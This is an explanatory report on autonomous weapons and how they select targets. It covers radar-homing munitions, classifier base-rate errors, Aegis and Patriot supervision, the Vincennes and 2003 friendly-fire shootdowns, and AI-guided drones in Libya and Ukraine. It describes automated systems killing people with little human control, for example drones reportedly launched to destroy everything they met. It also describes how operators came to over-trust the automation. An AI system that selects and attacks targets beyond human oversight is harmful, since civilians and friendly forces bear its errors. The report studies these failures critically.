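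How reasonable that expectation is depends on how many other ships are nearby. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 6 km in ten minutes. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and the operator does not know which way the ship will turn, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 120 square kilometres. In an empty ocean, the first ship the seeker finds is almost certainly the right one. In a busy strait it may well be the wrong one, and the operator's intention has no effect on the seeker. Sari argues that a weapon has begun to select targets once an operator sets it to accept any member of a class within a search area. Its seeker and software may be the same as when the operator fires at a particular ship.

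*Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) describes a 2013 test in which an American bomber launched an experimental missile off southern California. The crew directed the missile for the first half of its flight. It then broke contact, singled out an unmanned freighter from three ships, and struck it. Whether this was target selection by the missile depends on what the crew had loaded into it. If it carried a description that fitted only the freighter, a person had chosen the target, but if the description fitted all three ships, the missile selected the target.

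### Harpy and Brimstone

There is less doubt that the Israeli Harpy selects its own targets, because it was built to search for them. It is a loitering munition that finds and attacks radar installations. According to SIPRI, it grew out of Israel's experience in Lebanon in 1982, when Israel destroyed many Syrian air-defence sites with the help of decoy drones and missiles that home on radar signals. The operator chooses an area and launches the Harpy without needing to know where any radar is, or whether there is one.

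The Harpy circles and compares each radar signal it picks up with a stored library of signals from hostile air defences. It dives on a transmitter that matches, but breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. In Sari's analysis, people have decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and set the required level of certainty, while the weapon determines that a particular transmitter is one of those radars.

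Sari contrasts the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes on radar signals. A HARM crew normally fires at a radar it has already identified, and the missile arrives soon afterwards. The Harpy's crew does not assign it a particular radar, so the weapon selects one itself. It can search for about two and a half hours, and a later model, the Harpy NG, can search for nine. SIPRI adds that newer versions can carry a list of priorities and turn to secondary targets if they cannot find the preferred kind.

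The Harpy's sensor detects only radar signals. A radar parked beside a school emits the same signal as one in an empty field, so the person who chooses the area has to know about the school before launch.

Brimstone, a British missile that entered service in 2005, uses the method against vehicles. The Royal Air Force wanted a weapon to attack large Soviet tank formations from aircraft that could not survive for long above them. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes two ways of firing the original version. In direct mode, the pilot designates a target before release. In indirect mode, the missile flies to a "kill box" beyond the pilot's view and uses a short-wavelength radar to search it for vehicles. The radar produces images sharp enough for recognition software to evaluate.

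*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a squadron weapons leader's presentation to an American audience, lists what the crew had to enter: the target's expected position, where to start and stop searching, where to self-destruct if no target was found, and the mode of attack. In column mode, each missile in a salvo attacks a different vehicle in the line, according to the order of release. A crew could therefore assign a missile to the third vehicle in a column that nobody on the aircraft had seen.

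The software then had to reject everything in the box that was not armour. The defence website Think Defence says in *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile that arms RAF Typhoons* that the software could distinguish a main battle tank from a truck. SIPRI cites reports that it could also identify buses, cars and buildings as invalid targets. The public evidence is weaker than these claims suggest. Mulholland reported 21 hits from 22 missiles in the 2005 trials, while Think Defence gives 30 from 31 for tests in California that October. Both results are impressive, but they measure how often missiles hit targets on a test range, not how often they would have attacked buses if buses had been there.

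The air force's rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan called for a person in the loop, so in 2007 it ordered a version of the missile with an added laser seeker, which let a crew select one vehicle by marking it and guide the missile to it. The manufacturer's datasheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2025), lists laser guidance, combined laser and radar guidance, and "fire-and-forget" as the current missile's three modes.

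The radar-only version was used in combat in open desert. On 15 September 2011, two British aircraft fired 22 missiles, including one salvo of 12, at a concentration of Libyan government armour near Sebha, about 400 miles south of Tripoli. CSIS records seven or eight armoured vehicles destroyed and no reported harm to civilians. The crews had already located the formation, so they knew roughly what the missiles would detect, and the missiles only had to spread their strikes across the vehicles. Brimstone is still in use. According to Think Defence, the Ministry of Defence said on 19 October 2026 that it had cleared the latest version for the Protector drone.

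### Hand-written and learned profiles

For all of these weapons, engineers chose which features to measure and based the target profile on them. This method can produce even an elaborate profile. Kongsberg, the Norwegian manufacturer of the Naval Strike Missile, told a conference that operators turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models, which the missile compares with the image from its infrared seeker. The company says the probability of hitting a civilian ship by mistake is close to zero, but nobody outside the company and its customers can easily check this.

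A trained image classifier learns the features from examples instead. Engineers collect thousands of pictures and label each one "tank", "lorry" and so on. A program then adjusts the millions of numbers in a neural network until the network's outputs agree with the labels. Given a new picture, the network produces a score for each class, and the weapon treats a score above some threshold as a match.

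A tank looks different from the front, from above, in shadow or half behind a wall, and no engineer could write rules for every case. A neural network can handle many of these cases if its training examples are varied enough. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, lists neural networks and pattern recognition in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) among the advances that have widened the range of targets a weapon can recognise. Civilian industry has developed much of this technology. *Warfare* (2026), an introductory overview, notes that self-driving cars and weapons use very similar computer vision, although the training data may differ.

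Errors are harder to foresee with a neural network. Anyone can list other things heavy enough to set off the 150-kilogram mine, but a network's target profile is spread across all of its numbers, so nobody can read such a list out of it. The network may also rely on a feature that happened to accompany the target in training. In 2016, researchers at the University of Washington deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow and labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

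A commander cannot count on a low score to warn that an object is unfamiliar. A simple classifier divides its score among the classes it was trained on, so an object that belongs to none of them may still get a high score for one. If the training pictures were taken during a European summer, the error rate in a snowstorm or a desert town could be much higher than in tests, and nobody would know how much higher without testing in those conditions. SIPRI found that suitable data were scarce for many kinds of target, especially people, and that governments often kept the data they had classified.

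Hand-written profiles can be very crude, and a good classifier may well make fewer mistakes in total. But a commander who knows that buses match a profile can keep the weapon away from bus routes. Commanders can't easily take that kind of precaution against a mistake nobody has thought of.

In 2017 SIPRI reported that developers of target recognition were still using machine learning only in experiments. Two years later the Israeli company Rafael announced a machine-learning version for its SPICE-250 guided bomb, and various drones now use similar methods. Sari compares the bomb with the Harpy, which recognises a hostile radar by the signal that makes it a hostile radar. A SPICE-250 that searched for mobile air defences would recognise them by learned visual features that tend to go with them. The legal category might be clear to the officer who approved it, but the weapon would make mistakes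 when the features did not match the category.

Sari also worries about a system that adjusts its own profile, because it would be changing the class of targets that people had approved. Rafael says the bomb learns the target's characteristics before the strike, which suggests that the profile is fixed by launch.

### When lawful targets are rare

Suppose a weapon searches an area containing 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. Its classifier detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It marks 19 real targets (0.95 × 20) and 49 other objects (0.05 × 980), so only 19 of its 68 selections, or 28%, are correct.

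The classifier is correct about 95% of the objects it examines, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure. But non-targets outnumber real targets 49 to 1, so the classifier selects more non-targets than real targets, even though it recognizes most real targets and misidentifies only a small share of non-targets. Statisticians call the share of real targets in the whole group the base rate. The next table shows results for the same classifier at different base rates.

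| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Real targets marked | Other objects marked | Share of selections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% |

A test that uses equal numbers of tanks and lorries corresponds to the top row. A commander who relied on its result in a town would be badly misled. The base rate can also fall during an attack, as real targets leave or the weapons destroy them while civilian vehicles remain.

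Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct selections much more than improving detection does. If the classifier found all 20 targets, that share would rise only from 28% to 29%. For the share to reach 90%, the classifier could wrongly mark only about 2 of the 980 other objects, a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.2% instead of 5%. Operators can get closer to this rate by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more real targets.

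A second check would help too, if its errors were independent of the first check's. If the 68 marked objects went through another test with the same error rates, about 18 real targets and 2 or 3 others would remain, so 88% of the selections would be right. Running the same classifier again would help much less, because a lorry that it mistook for a missile launcher from its outline will have the same outline a second later. A different kind of sensor, or a person with time to look, is more likely to catch the mistake.

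The example simplifies a real attack. A weapon with one warhead strikes only one object, and if it selects the one with the highest score, it may do better than 28%. False alarms will also be spread unevenly, with a farmer's tractor at more risk than a bicycle. An attacker still needs to know how many harmless objects are in the area, and in war that is often guesswork.

A weapon that searches for air-defence radars at sea would examine far fewer than 1,000 objects, because most things at sea transmit nothing. Suppose it picks up 25 transmitters, 20 of them on enemy warships. With the same error rates, it would select 19 real targets and an average of 0.25 other objects, so about 99% of its selections would be right. The error rates should also be lower, since an air-defence radar transmits differently from the navigation radar on a merchant ship. The Harpy cannot detect what surrounds its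 target, but this matters less at sea than on land because few civilians are near warships. However, a neutral navy may own the same model of radar as the enemy.

A person in a town is a hard case for the opposite reasons. Thousands of people may match the profile "human being", few of them may be fighters, and any of them may have family in the next room. Of the weapons in SIPRI's survey, only robotic sentry guns used recognition software to detect people. The software could establish only that the target was human, though one model, since retired, could also recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender. In Article 36's podcast *Target profiles and labels*, members of the group say that a machine matches a simplified pattern and does not genuinely recognise a person as a person.

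Better cameras would reduce some of these errors, but much of the difficulty would remain. An air-defence radar is a military object because of what it does, and its transmissions are evidence of that function. Whether a person may lawfully be attacked, however, depends on facts that an image often does not show, such as whether they belong to an armed force, are taking part in the fighting, or are trying to surrender. A man in a doorway with a telephone may be directing mortar fire or calling his mother, and even the sharpest image of him would look the same in either case.

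## How much control did people keep over the early systems?

A missile flying at a warship is much easier to recognise than an enemy in a doorway, but the crew has very little time to respond. If a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, flying at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile will hit in 50 seconds. A gun with a range of 1.5 km can reach it only in the last 5 seconds. If an officer takes 3 of those seconds to approve the shot, the missile will be 600 metres away when the gun fires, and its debris may hit the ship even if the gun destroys it.

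The crew has to do everything else in the 45 seconds before that. If the radar and computer need 5 seconds to establish a track, and the crew needs another 25 to report it, discuss it and give an order, 15 seconds remain. A missile flying at 700 metres per second would arrive about 21 seconds after detection, nearly 9 seconds before the same crew had finished.

Engineers were automating air defence for this reason during the Second World War. SIPRI traces the first automatic system, the Mark 56, to Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Armoured vehicles have even less time to react than ships. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds, so a defence that waited for human approval would act too late. The oldest vehicle defence in SIPRI's survey entered service in 1978.

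Leaving the automation off has also led to deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired.

### What a supervisor could do

Three American systems show the range of control crews had. Phalanx is the ship's gun described earlier. Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of a cruiser or destroyer, and Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile defence. Each had a mode in which a person approved every shot and another in which the computer fired unless a person stopped it.

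| System and mode | What the machine does | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | Finds and tracks a threat, recommends firing | Presses the fire button |
| Phalanx, automatic | Also opens fire | Can order "hold fire", before or during an attack |
| Aegis, manual and semi-automatic settings | Tracks aircraft and missiles, helps plan the shot | Orders each launch |
| Aegis, fully automatic | Launches at any track that meets rules the crew entered earlier | Writes the rules, can stop the launch |
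| Patriot, semi-automatic | Classifies tracks and supports the engagement | Authorises each engagement |
| Patriot, automatic | Fires at tracks it classifies as threats | Can halt the engagement or abort the missile in flight |

Armed forces did not use the automatic modes for everything. According to SIPRI, Aegis crews kept theirs for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

John Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Safeguard could fire freely because no airliners fly that high. Patriot operates in lower and far more crowded airspace, and Hawley's early studies found its logic too "brittle" for those conditions, meaning that it could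 not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The mode also gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement once it had begun.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Outside analysts soon disputed how many missiles Patriot had stopped, but the Army left the war confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on it, which by his own account had no effect.

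When a semi-autonomous system fails, the machine may have selected the wrong object, a person may have misjudged correct information, or a part may have broken. These failures need different remedies, but people often confuse them.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

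The machine's data were correct. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting a civilian code throughout. It was at 12,950 feet and 385 knots when the ship fired its first missile. The crew reported shooting down an Iranian F-14 fighter descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots.

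The mistaken identity probably came from awkward equipment. When an operator selected the aircraft on his console as it took off, the receiver that read identification codes did not follow it. For almost 90 seconds, the receiver stayed set to the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. It appears to have picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator reported an F-14.

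The error about altitude is harder to explain. A petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already believe. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, also thought the petty officer might have read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft and others might have mistaken it for altitude. One supervisor kept recalling a figure of 7,800 feet, which was the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

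The crew had chances to catch the mistake. One officer warned that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers also held fire at 20 nautical miles, although his air-warfare adviser had asked to engage. But the adviser then passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking his own console. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. He turned the firing key himself. The ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

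The frigate USS Sides was watching the same aircraft from about 18 nautical miles away. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat to his ship, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a commercial flight.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. But all of them considered Rogers's decision reasonable, and Crowe mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The tapes are more trustworthy than this verdict, since the armed forces were judging their own officers. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian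 waters, although its crew had said in radio warnings that it was in international waters.

This was mainly an error of human judgement, but the equipment made it easier to commit. The large screens Rogers watched could not show altitude, and Crowe recommended a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. *Machine Failing* (2024) includes the Vincennes among military accidents caused partly by flaws in procurement and software development.

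A fully automatic Aegis would probably not have fired on the airliner if the crew's rules had covered only low, fast missiles. Looser rules could have included the airliner, so this case is not a general argument for removing people.

### Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's automated system mistook a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait for an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for their radar, fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

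A British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover many models from around the world. The Tornado did not answer the battery's radio query, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and Patriot would have reclassified it.

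Commanders responded by putting their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before each shot. This precaution failed on 2 April. According to Hawley, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* lists the F-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, among the dead.

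An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The error began with a false target and became fatal because a person misunderstood which mode the machine was in.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns and a third incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy battery and fired on it. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

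The task force had too little data to determine every cause, but it identified three weaknesses. The radio system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share a reliable picture of the sky, so a battery could be operating almost alone. Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but this war had about 41,000 friendly flights and 9 enemy missiles that threatened defended areas.

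Patriot fired at two friendly aircraft, or only about one for every 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of the eleven targets it engaged. This is another example of the base-rate problem. The comparison is rough, because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several.

Hawley blamed the Army for trusting the automation naively and not preparing crews to supervise it. After 1991 it had cut crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people. Crews practised "rote drills" and moved on before they became expert. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

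Hawley had warned of these problems, so he had some interest in being proved right, but the Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. The Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. In 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short, and similar incidents were occurring in tests.

### Guns that hit the wrong thing

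Phalanx has also fired at the wrong object. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was killed. The gun worked mechanically, but the system had selected the wrong target without a person choosing it.

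During an exercise in 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected and survived. The gun had locked onto the wrong object, but investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear. Phalanx's tests of path and speed could not distinguish the aircraft from the practice target, so the crew had to wait until only one was in range.

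A much deadlier accident may not have involved target selection. On 12 October 2007, at a South African army exercise near Lohatla, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of line and fired a burst into neighbouring positions, killing nine soldiers and wounding about 14. The gun had two 35 mm barrels and could aim under computer control. Early press reports mentioned a suspected software fault, and headlines about a "robot cannon" soon followed.

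The official explanation, given in January 2008, was that a small pin had sheared, which let the gun turn when it should have stayed in place. A mechanical failure seems more likely than the computer failure some writers still cite, because there is no good evidence that the gun's computer had identified the soldiers as targets. A broken part can also make a hand-aimed gun dangerous, and a supervisor could not have prevented this failure even with a perfect view of the computer's processing. Even if a software fault did move the gun, the accident differs from the Jarrett's, in which the machine picked out an object and attacked it.

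### Sentries on land borders

The case for automatic fire is much weaker at a land border. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second takes 11 minutes to cover a kilometre, which is plenty of time for a guard to look at a screen and give an order. Armies wanted robotic sentries mainly because watching an empty fence is dull and takes many soldiers.

South Korea tested Samsung's SGR-A1, a machine gun with cameras and heat sensors, for its heavily armed border with North Korea. The gun could ask an intruder for a password and recognise raised arms as surrender. Accounts differ on whether it could fire by itself. In 2007 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that a person was supposed to decide whether to shoot, but that the gun also had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision. In 2010 a Samsung spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the robots could not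 automatically fire at what they detected.

Both accounts of the SGR-A1 could be true if Samsung built an automatic mode and then disabled it or left it out of the version it supplied. That happened with another South Korean sentry gun, the Super aEgis II. Its maker, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that the original could fire automatically, but that customers had asked for safeguards, so the company required an operator to enter a password before the gun could shoot. This explanation is only a guess for the SGR-A1, and an outsider could not have confirmed it by looking at the gun, because the difference may have been a few lines of software.

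In the late 2000s Israel installed remotely controlled machine guns, made by Rafael, in armoured towers along the Gaza border. Cameras and other sensors alerted soldiers in a control room, who studied the image, sought permission and fired with a joystick. In 2007 Defense News reported that the army eventually wanted the system to work without human intervention, but would at first require a person to approve each shot. Later public accounts describe soldiers firing the guns, so the guns count as remote-controlled weapons with automated detection.

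The operator at Gaza had more time than the captain of the Vincennes, but a harder judgement to make. A soldier watching a figure near the fence may not know whether it is a fighter, a farmer or a child, and the sensors that raised the alarm can't distinguish between them.

### How common automatic engagement was

By April 2017 SIPRI had collected data on 381 military systems, of which 175 carried weapons and 195 did not. It was unclear whether the other 11 were armed. Of the 381 systems, 49 (13%) could engage targets by themselves, and most of these were defences against incoming fire. Loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons in the survey known to find and attack targets by themselves.

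The survey concentrated on the largest arms-producing countries, so its percentages do not describe the whole world. The figure of 49 is also uncertain. In a footnote to that figure, SIPRI says it could not determine from open sources whether the recognition software was connected to automatic firing, although this caveat would better fit the 31 systems that SIPRI listed separately as unclear.

SIPRI found automatic air defences in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. Only ten countries had developed or bought automatic defences for vehicles. The American military had tested these but held off adopting them, partly because their explosive charges could hurt nearby soldiers and civilians.

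### What a veto is worth

A supervisor with seconds to act can stop a bad shot only if he has information the machine lacks or notices its error. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute but almost no independent information. More time would have helped them less than a working radio query or a link to other radars. The Defense Science Board also proposed safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which protect pilots before anyone has to decide whether to fire.

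A supervisor's veto can also let missiles through. In 2003, Patriot engaged nine missiles and two aircraft. If a more cautious supervisor had stopped half of the wrong shots but hesitated too long over one in ten of the right ones, the supervisor would on average have saved one aircraft and let 0.9 missiles through. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on where the missile lands and what it carries, and in 2003 commanders feared chemical warheads.

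The Army faced this choice after the F-18's loss. The Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done. Experiments on automation bias, covered in later sections, help explain why people find supervision so difficult, but the 2003 crews also had too little time, training and information.

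These cases also give a skewed impression of how often automatic defences fail, because governments investigate disasters far more thoroughly than successes. The same task force that examined Patriot's shootdowns judged that it had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them did any damage. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a missile about a mile from the ship in the Red Sea. It drew some news reports but no investigation like the Vincennes inquiry. Near misses are even harder to count. Hawley heard anecdotes of Patriot almost hitting friendly aircraft in 1991, and there is no public count of the times a supervisor saved a friendly aircraft by holding fire.

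## What do current weapons select for themselves?

Automatic defences mostly fire at missiles and aircraft. Since 2020, UN investigators, officials and arms makers have also described drones that search for people, vehicles or buildings on the ground and attack without a pilot choosing the target. The table shows how strong the evidence is for the four cases that have drawn the most attention. "Confirmed" means an official record or a physical examination supports the point. "Claimed" means it rests on the word of a maker or a party to the war, and "inferred" means someone worked it out from indirect signs.

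| Case | The weapon was there | Its software selected the target | People died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Confirmed | Inferred, and denied by Turkey | Not established |
| Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Unnamed Ukrainian drone, Crimea, reported in 2026 | Claimed | Claimed | None reported |
| Russian Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Confirmed | Inferred from wreckage by Ukrainian investigators | Confirmed |

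The grades vary within a single case because it is much easier to show that a drone exploded somewhere than to show that its software selected what it hit.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives on its target. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), an analysis by the law professor Hitoshi Nasu, describes it as an anti-personnel weapon that uses a trained classifier, unlike the Harpy, which homes in on radars.

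The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, held Turkey responsible for sending the Kargu-2 to forces allied with the government in Tripoli. In two paragraphs on those forces' 2020 offensive against Khalifa Haftar's troops, the panel wrote that remotely piloted combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" attacked convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

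News reports soon described this as the first killing by an autonomous drone, which the panel had not claimed. Because the panel wrote "or", the passage doesn't specify which kind of drone attacked the retreating troops. The remark about programming describes what the Kargu-2 could do without a radio link, but the passage gives no date, place or victim for any attack in which it did so.

The casualties in the next paragraph of the UN report are Pantsir air-defence systems, which the panel says suffered losses even when their crews switched from radar to cameras. An article from The Verge, which the ICRC reprints in its online casebook, made them sound like deaths by saying that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drones. The article does note, as Nasu does, that the panel never said outright that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone.

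The Turkish manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, conceded that Turkey could field such a capability but said that a person always controlled the attack. Turkey was accused of breaking an embargo, so it had good reason to play the story down, but the panel published too little to prove Demir wrong.

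The focus on the Kargu-2 also drew attention away from a Harpy, which the panel identified in April 2020 and listed among the weapons sent to the same side. Nobody disputes that the Harpy selects the radars it attacks.

Nasu thought the search for a first victim was misguided. He was more concerned with whether the drone could recognise someone who was wounded or surrendering, which matters a great deal if operators send it after retreating troops. A camera might pick up a dropped rifle but could easily miss that a man is unconscious.

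### How jamming moved guidance on board

The pilot of a small attack drone normally needs two radio links, one to send commands and one to receive video. A jammer drowns them out with noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. Suppose a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 200 metres from a jammer on the vehicle it is attacking. The jammer is 50 times closer, so if both transmitters are equally powerful, its signal reaches the drone 50² = 2,500 times more strongly. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The link therefore tends to fail in the last few seconds of the attack, when the pilot most needs it.

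Russia and Ukraine have dealt with this in two main ways. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect, although the cable adds weight and can snag. Others carry a small computer that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a truck in the video and marks it. The software follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into the truck, even if the radio link is lost.

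In 2024 the NZ Herald carried a New York Times account of a demonstration outside Kyiv. Oleksii Babenko, chief executive of the drone company Vyriy, rode a motorcycle while a drone that had locked onto him used its camera to follow him. The drone flew itself but did not select him as its target. Armed drones that work this way are semi-autonomous, like a missile that locks on before launch.

By January 2026, both armies had drones that could complete the final seconds of an attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), which also summarizes reporting by The New York Times, names the Bumblebee as one of the jam-resistant models that Ukraine has. *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of a December 2025 New York Times Magazine article, reports that drones under full human control were far more abundant than these and caused most battlefield wounds.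 At that time, no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission.

The best-known performance figures come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who estimated in 2025 that onboard guidance raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten, which explains the appeal of a guidance computer costing a few hundred dollars. Bondar also reported that Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, of which about 10,000, or roughly 0.5%, were AI-guided.

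Those hit rates depend heavily on the pilots, the weather and the jamming, and much of the information behind them comes from Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. They also measure how often a drone reaches the object its pilot marked. No credible hit rate is public for drones that find their own targets, and a useful one would have to include how often the drone hit the wrong thing.

### Drones that search for their own targets

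A drone that searches for its own targets can use the same airframe, camera and computer as one that only completes an attack on a target a pilot has marked. The searching drone navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images, and it attacks whatever its classifier matches to a target profile. It needs no communications link because no pilot marks the target.

Several makers and governments have reported weapons that select their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator, though this is a maker's claim about its own product. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets. The service inferred this from recovered drones, so the claim has some physical evidence behind it, but it comes from Russia's enemy.

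New Scientist published a more dramatic claim in June 2026. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal writes that a manufacturer "confirmed" the killings, but that word is too strong for a manufacturer's own account. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) identifies him as the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

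Kokhanovskyy also said that the drones sent back no video, so whoever counted the dead must have learned of them another way, perhaps from a second drone. The claim remains unproved, but it is plausible because by 2024 the components were cheap and a rule to attack everything is the easiest kind to program. Under such a rule, protecting civilians depends almost entirely on the people who choose the area, as with the German homing torpedoes of 1943.

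Those torpedoes also make it doubtful that any of these cases was a first. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the new element was that software picked out individual people on land.

In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov described a separate programme to The New York Times two weeks after his six months as Ukraine's defence minister ended. He said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, and that nobody was yet mass-producing it. Fedorov was in a position to know, but he was also an enthusiast for robotic warfare who said he might join a company developing this weapon, and he did not say what the drone had hit.

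### The filling station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap drone that resembles a model aeroplane, hit a wall near a filling station and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage believe Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular filling station. They believe the drone then selected its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks.

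Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers built for robotics, inside the drones. The module's memory was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said it held images of the terrain and code showing what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

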